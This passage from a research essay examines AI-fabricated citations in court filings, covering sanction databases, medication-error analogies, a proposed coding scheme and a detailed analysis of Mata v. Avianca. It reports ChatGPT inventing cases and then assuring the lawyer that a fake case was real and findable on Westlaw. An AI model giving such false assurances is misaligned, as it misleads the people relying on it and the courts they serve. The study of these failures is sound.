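*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines which American lawyers submitted these filings. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, downloaded the database on 9 October 2025 and selected 117 cases that appeared to involve lawyers or paralegals. One was a duplicate and two involved pro se litigants, which left 114. The database has no field for firm size, so Pfefferkorn read the orders, searched the court files if an order did not name the lawyer, and took firm sizes from websites and industry directories. Sometimes Pfefferkorn had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

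Because some cases involved more than one firm, the sample contained 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 (50%) were lawyers working alone, 51 (40%) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and 11 were larger firms. The lawyer with the false material represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so small firms could account for many of the errors without being more careless than large ones. The study does not compare their share of the errors with their share of court work. Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers with little support find AI tools especially attractive, which seems plausible. Large firms may also make as many errors but catch more of them before filing. The sample doesn't show which explanation is right. Five lawyers appear in several of the sample's cases,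 one of them in four cases within 30 days.

The tool was known in only 34 of the 114 cases (30%). A version of ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in 6, and Anthropic's Claude in 5. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries, or 20%, down from 30%. About half of the 117 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and about 30 to 40 mentioned products sold specifically to lawyers. In most of the entries without a named tool, the tool field contained only "Implied" or "Unidentified".

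ChatGPT may appear most often in these figures because most lawyers used it, not because it is the least reliable tool. Comparing the tools would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with each, which the database does not record.

### Other counts

The warnings that Westlaw and Lexis put on decisions with suspect citations offer another way to count. UNC Law Library compared the totals for American courts in early June 2026:

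| Source | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are fairly close, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. The rules for inclusion differ, since Charlotin looks for AI errors and the companies flag citations they cannot verify. The companies may also be missing state decisions that reached Charlotin by referral. Technical problems can also make a count wrong. The librarian who made the comparison had set up an automatic alert for new Westlaw cases, and it stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its warning.

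UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* gives the library's own tally of federal cases as 367 for 2025 and more than 225 for the first three months of 2026.

Britain has its own trackers. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025. By October 2026, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had 100 entries. Of these, 64% involved people without lawyers, 18% involved lawyers or their firms, and the rest involved mixed or unclear roles. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

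The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for a wider range of AI problems, including undisclosed use, and found at least 25 cases from 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one in which a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice. This was serious professional misuse of AI, but it didn't involve citations, so a search only for fake citations could miss it.

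### What a single entry reveals

One of the more informative entries from November 2025 concerns a lawyer in Kentucky. It looks like this, slightly reworded:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | *United States v. Thomas Czartorski, et al.* |
| Court | Federal court, Western District of Kentucky |
| Date | 10 November 2025 |
| Party using AI | Lawyer |
| AI tool | ChatGPT |
| Nature of hallucination | Fabricated case law (3), misrepresented case law (2) |
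| Outcome | Order to show cause |
| Monetary penalty | None entered |
| Details | The lawyer said he first researched cases, then gave them to ChatGPT and asked it to highlight helpful arguments |

It is clear from this entry what was wrong with the filing, but less clear how it happened. If the lawyer gave ChatGPT a list of cases, the three fabricated ones might have come from ChatGPT's answer or already been on the list, perhaps from an earlier AI search. He may have read the answer without opening the cases, or not read it at all. The entry does not record whether a colleague was supposed to check the draft, or how much time anyone had. So there is decent evidence of a model error, and the filing is evidence that no check worked, but a coder could not tell whether a check failed or nobody made one.

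Most entries contain less information. By a hand count of the same 50 entries, 29 involved pro se litigants, 19 lawyers, one an expert and one a judge. All 19 lawyer entries state the type of error, and nearly all give the number of errors of each type. Only two name the tool used, which was ChatGPT in the Kentucky case and Google's AI Overview in the English case *Choksi v IPS*. Only the Kentucky entry explains how the lawyer used the tool. None identifies a particular check that failed or a point where one person handed the work to another.

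The 19 entries provide little basis for classifying failures. Five have no outcome recorded, and only three include a sum of money. One of these sums is $1, listed next to a costs order in a Texas bankruptcy case, and is probably a placeholder. Four entries have a note about what happened. In one of them, the opposing party complained about citations to nonexistent cases, and the judge noted the complaint and dismissed the lawsuit because the court had no jurisdiction.

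Older and more famous cases can have much fuller entries. According to the several-paragraph entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they stood by the fake cases after the other side challenged them. Reason would call the limited access a latent condition. But a researcher who used only the well-documented cases would be studying the ones that attracted attention. For other cases, the entry is mainly useful for finding the order, which may not show who was supposed to check the work.

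### How an error gets into the record

An error enters the record only if it is still in the document when it is filed, somebody notices it and raises it with the court, and the judge mentions it in a decision that Charlotin or one of his contributors can find. Each step excludes some errors, and the missing errors are unlikely to be a random sample.

The opposing lawyer may see that a case is fake and say nothing, perhaps because the argument is weak anyway or the parties are about to settle. A judge can deal with the fake case in a few words at a hearing. One of the earliest entries, from Manchester in May 2023, is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette. Charlotin notes that there may never have been a formal decision, so without that report the incident would probably have gone unrecorded.

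Courts sometimes miss the error. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court adopted a lawyer's draft order that contained bogus citations. Busy judges often ask lawyers to draft orders for them, and an expert quoted in the article expects more cases like this one. No one knows how many such orders already exist.

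Whether anyone notices an error also depends on its kind, since a quick lookup exposes an invented case but not a misrepresented one. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the tracker in October 2026 (42%) included a real authority cited for something it did not support. The share among all filed errors, including those nobody noticed, could well be higher.

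### No denominator

Charlotin himself doubts that hallucinations are a major problem. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Nobody can judge whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many of those contained errors. Without the total number of AI-assisted filings, the sanction record can't be used to calculate an error rate, as the researchers in the Boston hospitals could by dividing their errors by some 700,000 doses.

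The 587 American lawyer entries could represent about 6,000 filings with an AI error if courts discuss one in ten of them in writing, or closer to 600,000 if they discuss one in a thousand. The database contains no evidence favouring either figure.

Researchers have tried to estimate AI use from the text of filings. The Executive Brief article *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* describes a study in which Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022.

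Detectors are an unreliable basis for such estimates. In the Stanford research, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* adds that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and that in one study, paraphrasing the AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

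To get around this, the Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors with filings from Charlotin's database, since these almost certainly contained AI text. They then estimated how many new filings were more like those than like filings from before ChatGPT. The researchers consider the results conservative. The people in Charlotin's database did not check their work. A lawyer who rewrites every AI sentence and looks up every case may produce a filing that resembles the old ones, so the method could miss the most careful users.

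Even a perfect count of AI-assisted filings would not yield an error rate, because the number of errors would still be unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that no opponent or judge had questioned.

### Near misses and unreported errors in medicine

Medication-safety researchers have reports of errors that somebody caught in time and studies that compare reported errors with those an independent search finds, both of which are largely absent from the sanction record.

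*Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* (Han, Heo and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,046 medication errors in South Korea from 2013 to mid-2021. Pharmacists or patients caught 7,985 of them (88.3%) before anyone took the medicine. Another 521 reached the patient, and the reports on the remaining 540 lacked enough information to tell whether the error reached the patient.

The errors that reached patients look very different from the full set. Nearly 90% of all the errors arose when a doctor prescribed the medicine, and about 97% of those were near misses, compared with only 18% of the pharmacy's own dispensing errors. As a result, dispensing accounted for 7% of all errors but 73% of the harmful ones. Someone who saw only the harmful errors would conclude that pharmacists were the weak point in the process, and would never learn that they had also stopped thousands of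 bad prescriptions. Everyone is in roughly this position with court filings, because a partner who misses a fake case may end up in a published order, while one who catches it just tells the associate to fix the brief.

The 88.3% is not a true interception rate, though. Most of the data came from voluntary reports, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that people may report near misses more often because they are easy to detect and report. The data also include insurance claims against pharmacists, which presumably contain few near misses. If law firms recorded their own near misses, the figures would have similar problems but would at least show where checks sometimes work.

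Reports also miss most errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two hospitals in Sydney and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Only 1.2 in every 1,000 had an incident report. There was evidence that staff had noticed 118 of the 539 errors that could have seriously affected a patient, and they reported seven. Staff may have noticed others without writing anything down, but probably not all the rest. The researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 medicines and found errors in 2,043 cases, none of which had a report.

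Macquarie University points out that the hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors. Similarly, a court could have many entries in Charlotin's database because its judges check citations carefully, or none because nobody checks them.

How many events a count misses depends on how they are detected. The review *Medication-related adverse events in health care* finds that direct surveillance and computerised searches detect up to eight times as many events as voluntary reporting. There is no good reason to apply that factor, or the far larger one from Sydney, to court filings. Lawyers do not volunteer their errors to Charlotin, and their opponents have a motive to expose those errors that hospital colleagues lack. But lawyers also have more to lose by admitting an error, and I know of no audit that measures the net effect of these pressures.

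Reports can also have too little detail to identify the cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. All of them omitted the event's location, and about a third omitted its date. Two were classified as deaths, although the person who reported each death did not blame the device. When a device did malfunction, it was often impossible to tell whether its AI component was responsible. Babic and colleagues also warn against judging a product by its number of reports without knowing how often people use it.

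### Other public records

The decision is one document in a court's file, which may also contain lawyers' answers to show-cause orders, sworn statements and hearing transcripts. According to Pfefferkorn, a 404 Media article about lawyers' explanations describes heavy caseloads, misplaced trust in colleagues and staff, health problems and caring for relatives. These accounts are self-serving, but they are among the few places where latent conditions appear.

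Disciplinary records can add what happened after the filing. The approved summary of *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado case from November 2023, records that the lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. A regulator has a reason to establish such facts even if the judge has already dealt with the filing. Charlotin's database already includes some disciplinary decisions, such as a public censure in New York, so a researcher who combines the sources has to avoid counting the same conduct twice.

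Decisions on bid protests, in which a company challenges the award of a US government contract, could add professionals other than lawyers to the record. A company can sometimes bring a protest without a lawyer, and a manager or consultant may then have written it. A database that sorts people into lawyers and pro se litigants might classify that manager as pro se, even though the manager worked in an office with colleagues, deadlines and perhaps someone who was supposed to check the document.

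## A coding scheme for court filings

To learn how AI errors get past professional checks, a researcher has to read the court orders and record the same facts about each one, using a form with fixed fields and rules for filling them in. No published study has coded the whole sanction record this way, so the scheme below is a proposal. Like the medication taxonomies, it has separate fields, so the coder can record how both the chatbot and the partner who signed the filing contributed to the failure.

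| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Stage of work | Where the false content entered (research, drafting or editing), and each later stage at which someone could have stopped it |
| False content | The number of fabricated citations, false quotations and misrepresented authorities |
| Active failure | What the tool and the people closest to the filing did wrong |
| Latent conditions | Older weaknesses, such as poor research access, short deadlines or unclear duties |
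| Interception | Who first caught the error, and whether that was before or after filing |
| Severity | A letter from A to I |
| Conduct after discovery | Whether those responsible corrected the error, kept quiet, denied it or repeated it |

The stage field records entry points and missed chances separately because the Boston hospital figures changed depending on the rule for counting missed chances. Readers can therefore count either way.

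Each entry also needs a label for how certain it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy of AI failures that marks every entry "known" or "potential", and those labels suit court orders well. An entry is known if the judge found it or the person admitted it, and potential if someone alleged it or the coder inferred it. If there is no evidence either way, the coder writes "unknown" rather than "no". For example, if an order doesn't mention deadlines, the coder marks time pressure as "unknown".

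Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. This scheme counts incidents by filing. A brief with nine fake cases is one incident, and a later letter defending those cases is coded under conduct after discovery. A new brief from the same lawyer with new fake cases is a second incident.

### Rules for the three kinds of failure

The coder records a *model error* if the tool's output was false given what the user asked for, as when a lawyer asks for real cases and the tool invents them. If a teacher asks for an imaginary case for a classroom exercise and a student later files it, the coder does not record a model error, because the tool did what the teacher asked. The same applies if a lawyer pastes in a draft that already contains an invented case and asks for better grammar, because the tool did not invent the case, although a warning would have been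 useful.

Most orders don't quote the prompt, but if a lawyer admits that a chatbot produced a fake case, it is reasonable to assume that nobody asked for one and to mark the model error as known. In the Kentucky case, ChatGPT may not have produced the fabricated citations, so the model error is only potential. In *Ayinde*, where the barrister denied using AI, the model error is unknown.

The coder records a *review failure* if someone skipped a check that was due, or made the check and missed the error. The entry names the person or tool and states whether the check was skipped, was too weak to find the error, or produced a warning that the person ignored, in which case more checking would not have helped. Whoever signs the filing, including a pro se litigant, always owes the court a check. An associate or paralegal owes one only if checking was part of their job.

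The rule for a *workflow failure* is harder to apply. The coder records one if a competent person in the same position would probably have failed too, or if nobody in the office had the job of checking. The signer still has a legal duty to check, but an office can fail to make checking anyone's task, as the law centre in *Ayinde* did with its barristers' citations.

To apply the first half of the rule, the coder imagines a careful lawyer with the same deadline, databases and instructions. With sixty citations to check in an hour, that lawyer would probably miss an error. If typing a single citation into a free website would have exposed the error, the careful lawyer would have caught it, and there is no workflow failure on this ground. This test is deliberately stricter than the one for a latent condition, because nearly every office has some weakness, and if any weakness were enough, nearly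 every case would be a workflow failure.

This kind of test can also be misused. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) criticise decision trees that hospitals use to judge whether a member of staff is to blame, because the trees sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable and neglect the messy conditions in which people acted. A case here can therefore be coded as both a workflow failure and a review failure, since a partner may have skipped a check that the firm had also made very hard to do.

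### Several codes for one case

Recording only the root cause of each fake citation would be a bad idea, even though it would be simpler. Peerally and colleagues describe a case that shows why. A surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Investigators found that an assistant had brought the wrong lens into the room, where there was already another, and that the double check had failed. The hospital made the surgeon individually responsible for selecting the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, this time chosen by a surgeon.

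The hospital's remedy resembles a court's reminder to the signing lawyer of the duty to check. It may fairly state who is responsible, but the next person to sign will still have the same two lenses in the room.

Investigators seem to prefer short explanations. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* calls the search for a single cause "root cause seduction" and notes that analyses often stop at human error. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* counted 923 contributing factors in 300 hospital investigations, an average of about three each, though 23% of investigations identified none. Many factors involved several levels of the organisation, so the researchers needed 1,458 codes for them, but 47% of those codes were about individual people.

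Allowing several codes also has a practical benefit, because a coder who has to choose one cause will probably choose the person the judge was able to punish. AI companies and legal databases can contribute to a failure, but they are not normally parties to the case. Peerally and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals, where some of those who contribute to an accident, such as the makers of drugs and equipment, are outside the hospital's control, and investigators then tend to put the responsibility back on the hospital.

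### A severity index for filings

The NCC MERP index grades an error by what happened to the patient. For a filing, the closest equivalent to the patient is the case, meaning the rights of the parties and of anyone else whose money, home or freedom depends on it. A fine for the lawyer does not affect the grade, just as disciplining a nurse does not change how much an overdose harmed the patient.

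| Grade | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Conditions could have led to false content, such as staff using chatbots with no rule on checking, but there was none |
| B | A draft contained false content, and someone caught it before filing |
| C | The false content reached the court but cost nobody significant work |
| D | The court or the opponent had to do extra work to expose the error or keep it from affecting the case |
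| E | A party suffered a temporary setback that required a remedy, such as a rejected brief that the party could file again |
| F | The setback prolonged the case, for example through a new hearing or an appeal |
| G | A party permanently lost something short of the whole case, such as an argument or part of a claim |
| H | A court had to step in to save a claim or someone's liberty |
| I | A party lost the claim or defence, or someone lost their liberty |

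As in the original, it is enough that the error may have contributed to the harm in the higher grades.

Almost everything in the sanction record is D or above. A and B involve no false filing, so judges have nothing to write about. C is rare because a judge normally discusses a fake case only after somebody has spent time looking for it. One probable example is in a footnote by Judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The lawyers who had cited fake cases hired their own counsel, whose first brief listed three of the same cases in its table of authorities. Counsel noticed the mistake and corrected it themselves. We know about it only because Castel was already writing about those three cases.

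The grade describes actual harm, and coders should keep it separate from the harm an error could have done. Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019) found in *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors* that researchers had used the NCC MERP index for both, sometimes without stating which. Their tool has a separate scale for each, and when the panel rates potential harm, it assumes that nobody noticed the error and that it reached the patient. Coders of filings could record potential harm in an extra column by asking what would have happened if the judge had believed the fake case.

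Grading errors by actual harm also introduces a bias. Gates and colleagues note that hospital staff can respond only to errors they detect, so grades that depend on the response miss undetected errors. This could matter a great deal for court filings, because an undetected fake case that persuades a judge and decides the outcome would deserve an I but would not appear in the sanction records.

### Coding *Mata v. Avianca*

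Castel's order is detailed enough to fill nearly every field. The codes below are an interpretation, because Castel was deciding on sanctions and had no reason to use these categories.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz continued to do the legal work.

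Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, wanted cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for a claim. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and Fastcase, the cheaper service it subscribed to, gave limited access to federal decisions. He tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a "super search engine". It first produced a general argument without any cases. When he asked it to "provide case law in support", and later to "show me more cases", it produced fictitious ones.

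LoDuca read the draft for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, and he signed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The court could not find several of the cases either and ordered LoDuca's side to supply copies. On 25 April they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

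| Field | Code for the filing of 1 March | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of work | Entered at research; missed chances at drafting and signing | Known |
| False content | Six fabricated citations, perhaps seven; several misrepresented authorities | Known |
| Model error | ChatGPT invented cases when asked for real ones | Known |
| Review failure (LoDuca) | Skipped the check | Known |
| Review failure (Schwartz) | Never had the full text of the invented cases; could not find one of them and cited it anyway | Known, except when he searched |
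| Latent conditions | Limited access to federal cases; no experience of ChatGPT or this area of law | Known |
| Workflow failure | One lawyer researched, another signed, and apparently nobody had the job of looking up the cases | Potential |
| Interception | None before filing; the opposing lawyers caught it two weeks later | Known |
| Severity | D | Known to be at least D |
| Conduct after discovery | Stood by the cases and made false statements to the court | Known |

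The possible seventh fabrication is *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, but the 2008 appeals court decision that Schwartz cited does not exist. Coders might disagree about whether this is a fabricated citation or a real case with the wrong details. It counts as fabricated here because the definition depends on whether the cited decision exists.

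Schwartz's search for *Varghese*, the most elaborate of the fake cases, is harder to code. He testified that he looked for the full decision, couldn't find it and cited it anyway because he did not believe ChatGPT could make up a case. But Castel notes that this answer could refer to a search before the 1 March filing or to one before the 25 April affidavit. If he searched before 1 March, he ignored the result of a check that had worked. If he searched only later, he may never have looked for *Varghese* before citing it. An evaluator would want to know which happened, because failing to search and disbelieving the results need different remedies.

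ChatGPT's assurance that the cases were real causes a similar problem. In screenshots Schwartz gave the court, he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT replied that it was and could be found on Westlaw and Lexis. This was certainly another model error, but the screenshots were undated and Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked. His affidavit in May strongly suggested that the answers had misled him before he submitted the cases. In June he declared that he had asked only after the show-cause order, when he already suspected the truth. If the June account is right, the assurance came about two months too late to have caused the filing. A coder should record the assurance and mark its contribution as unknown.

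The Fastcase subscription helps to explain why Schwartz went to ChatGPT, but a competent lawyer with the same tools could have found the problem. Schwartz admitted knowing that free websites would display a reported case if he entered its citation, and he said that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. A lawyer in LoDuca's position could have found the problem by looking up a single fake case. The order also does not describe a rush, since the court had granted an extra month to respond to Avianca.

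The second half of the workflow rule concerns whether anyone had the job of checking. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and there was no evidence that he asked Schwartz anything about the research. Castel mentioned no office rule in his findings about who looked up citations, so the workflow failure is coded as potential. Another coder might reasonably call it known, because the two men divided the work so that nobody checked the citations. Castel also did not identify the version of ChatGPT in the order or state whether the firm had previously given its lawyers any guidance on AI.

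The grade is D because the opposing lawyers and the court had to search for cases that did not exist, and the clerk of an appeals court had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of its decisions. Castel lists several harms but finds that delay was not among them, which counts against an F. The potential harm was greater, because Avianca might have had to defend a claim filed too late if everyone had believed the fake cases.

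The later false statements have their own field because they could not have caused the filing of 1 March. LoDuca told the court that he needed more time because he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz claimed to have used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, though it was the only source of his substantive arguments. Recording these disclosure failures in the same field as the missing check would make it look as if dishonesty had brought the fake cases into the brief.

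### Would two coders agree?

If another researcher would code the same orders differently, totals from the scheme mean little. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. Suppose that two coders independently read 50 orders and decide whether each involved a workflow failure. These are invented results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
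|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The coders agree on 15 + 25 = 40 of the 50 orders, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them says yes 40% of the time. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of orders and no in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, for a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

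κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* uses the common labels, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. The 80% agreement in the example is weaker than it sounds because some of it would be expected by chance.

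*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* reports that the kappa of 0.61 for the NCC MERP index came from 101 users who each classified the same 27 medication scenarios. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.41 to 0.81. Some users also had a flowchart, on paper or on a computer, but the flowcharts made no difference. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74. According to Gates and colleagues, the users had found the category definitions confusing, and the merged version combined C with D, and E with F and H.

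Merging C with D would be a poor choice for court filings because so much of the record probably falls in D. Coders might agree more often, but they could no longer separate a mistake that a lawyer quickly corrected from one that took the other side days to expose. Merging E with F and H would probably lose less information.

Agreement in ordinary work can be higher or lower than in that study. Gates and colleagues describe a study in which pharmacists and physicians used the index on 30 errors from patient charts and reached a kappa below 0.4. In *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, a recent study from Pakistan, a second pharmacist classified a 10% sample and kappa was 0.82. The difference may come from the cases, the training or the quality of the charts, so neither figure is a good predictor of agreement on court orders.

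Agreement also seems to depend on the kind of question. In the PIE study, pharmacists agreed well on whether a drug problem had been resolved (0.86) but much less on how severe it was (0.42), which the researchers attribute to the subjectivity of judging clinical impact. By analogy, coders of filings should mostly agree on who caught the error and how many cases were fake. I expect less agreement on workflow failures, because coders have to imagine how well a competent stranger would have done. A study using this scheme should therefore publish a kappa for each field, calculated before the coders discuss their disagreements.

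### The objection that the categories are empty

One objection to this scheme is that every AI-invented case that reaches a filing is, by definition, both a model error and a review failure. The tool produced false content, which is a model error, and the signer had a duty to check it but let it through, which is a review failure. A researcher could therefore report a rate of 100% for both without reading a single order.

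Agreement about a category that fits every case cannot show that coders can recognise it, as calculating kappa also shows. Suppose two coders each find a review failure in 49 of 50 orders but disagree about which order is the exception. They agree on 48 orders, or 96%, but chance agreement at those rates is 96.08%, so kappa is about −0.02, slightly worse than guessing. If both coders find a review failure in all 50 orders, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

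I think the objection is right about the yes-or-no totals, and nobody should publish them as findings. The categories can still be useful. The definition guarantees that some check failed in *Mata*, but not that LoDuca read for grammar or that Schwartz cited a case he couldn't find. Such details will differ across filings and can be counted. The workflow code also varies, because a fake case can get past a signer who had every chance to catch it.

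One code can also apply without the other outside the set of filed fabrications. A fake case that a partner catches in a draft is a model error without a review failure. If a chatbot summarises a real case correctly and the lawyer then exaggerates the holding, the lawyer has misrepresented an authority and there may be a review failure, but there is no model error. Law firms that logged their own near misses would have plenty of cases in which only one code applies. *Root Cause Analysis*, an article about hospital investigations, warns that labelling particular factors as causes can put too much emphasis on single holes in the Swiss cheese model's layers of defence and obscure how those layers relate. It is therefore more useful to study which kinds of model error tend to get past which kinds of check than to count how often each code appears.

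### Comparison with schemes for AI incidents

Researchers have also classified AI incidents in general. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures between people and AI agents, which are systems that act for their users. From 3,754 records in two public incident databases, they retrieved 979 that seemed relevant and kept 695 after removing duplicates and reading the sources. They used these to define 12 types of failure, such as users being unable to tell where information came from, or an error going unnoticed until it affected someone.

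Like the scheme for filings, Wang and colleagues' scheme allows several codes per incident. After more than sixteen rounds of revising the definitions, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and reached kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 types. This is encouraging because they too worked from public accounts. They reached this agreement partly by coding only what the sources showed and not what people intended, which is a good reason to record a slip or a mistake in a court case only if the person explained their thinking. They also warn that their counts describe the documented incidents and not how often agents fail. The same limit applies to the sanction record.

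Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT would probably count as unclear provenance, since ChatGPT presented invented text as the work of real courts. LoDuca is harder to classify because he never used ChatGPT, and a scheme for interactions between a person and an agent has no natural place for a colleague who signs a filing without checking it.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) is less closely related to legal work. It sorts 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components into 23 types of technical failure, and explicitly excludes organisational failures such as understaffing. Its kappa of 0.84 was measured after two rounds of reconciling differences, so it probably overstates how well two coders who had not worked together would agree.

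Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies of why an incident happened from taxonomies of the harm it did, and think a database can usefully have both. The scheme for filings uses failure codes for the causes and a severity grade for the harm. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every incident without becoming too coarse to be informative. Exclusive categories seem like the wrong goal for failures in court filings, because *Mata* needs at least one code for a model error and two for review failures.

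The existing framework closest to this scheme is in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which also treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes and divides them into three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including the training data they used. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a source behind a paywall. Cognitive errors, the causes closest to the incident, are the agent's own failures to understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues accept that a factor can belong to two categories, and advise putting it in whichever one best helps to find a remedy.

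This framework divides the model error much more finely than the scheme for filings does, but it needs better evidence. Ezell and colleagues want the agent's activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools so that they can test possible causes. Court orders rarely contain any of this. *Mata* is a partial exception because Schwartz filed his whole exchange with ChatGPT. The exchange shows that he told the chatbot to argue for one side in his first prompt, and that the chatbot stated the law in his favour before he had asked for any cases.

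## Model errors: what the tool got wrong

Inventing a case and misquoting a real one are both model errors, but a test designed to find one can easily miss the other. Evaluators therefore need to know what kind of false content the tool produced and what the user had asked it to do.

### Five types of false citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort false citations into five types, based on filings that judges had criticised. They fit the labels in Charlotin's database roughly as follows:

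| Type | What is wrong | Closest database label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | Fabricated |
| Mismatched name | The name and the number belong to different cases | Usually fabricated |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the page cited does not support the point | None |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | False quotes |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the claim | Misrepresented |

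In a Nevada lawsuit, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited *Graham v. Nyquist (1974)*, which does not exist. A lawyer in Pennsylvania gave *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct", but the quotation is not in the decision. In another Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff has to show, but the decision contains no such rule.

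Liu and colleagues' example of a wrong-page error is a lawyer who gave no page numbers at all, which is a slightly different problem. A better example comes from their check of appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, where a brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68. Other briefs misspelt case names, and one gave volume 216 instead of 276. People made all of these mistakes before ChatGPT existed, so a wrong page or number is weak evidence that anyone used AI.

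Citations whose case name and number don't match are the hardest type to code, because the error may be a one-digit typo in the citation of a real case, which takes ten minutes to sort out, or a fabricated citation that attaches a real number to an invented case, like the housing case in *Ayinde*. An evaluator should probably count typos and fabrications separately, even though both fail the same database lookup.

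A filing can also get the law wrong without any of the five errors. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for AI agents that do legal work, has categories for confusing the rank of legal sources and for leaving out an exception to a rule. A filing may also apply the wrong version of a law that has changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case from 2014 in which a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment. A model given the current text of the relevant section answered that she was entitled to the money. But Parliament did not add siblings to the section until 2015, so she was not entitled to it under the text in force at the time.

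### Why models invent sources

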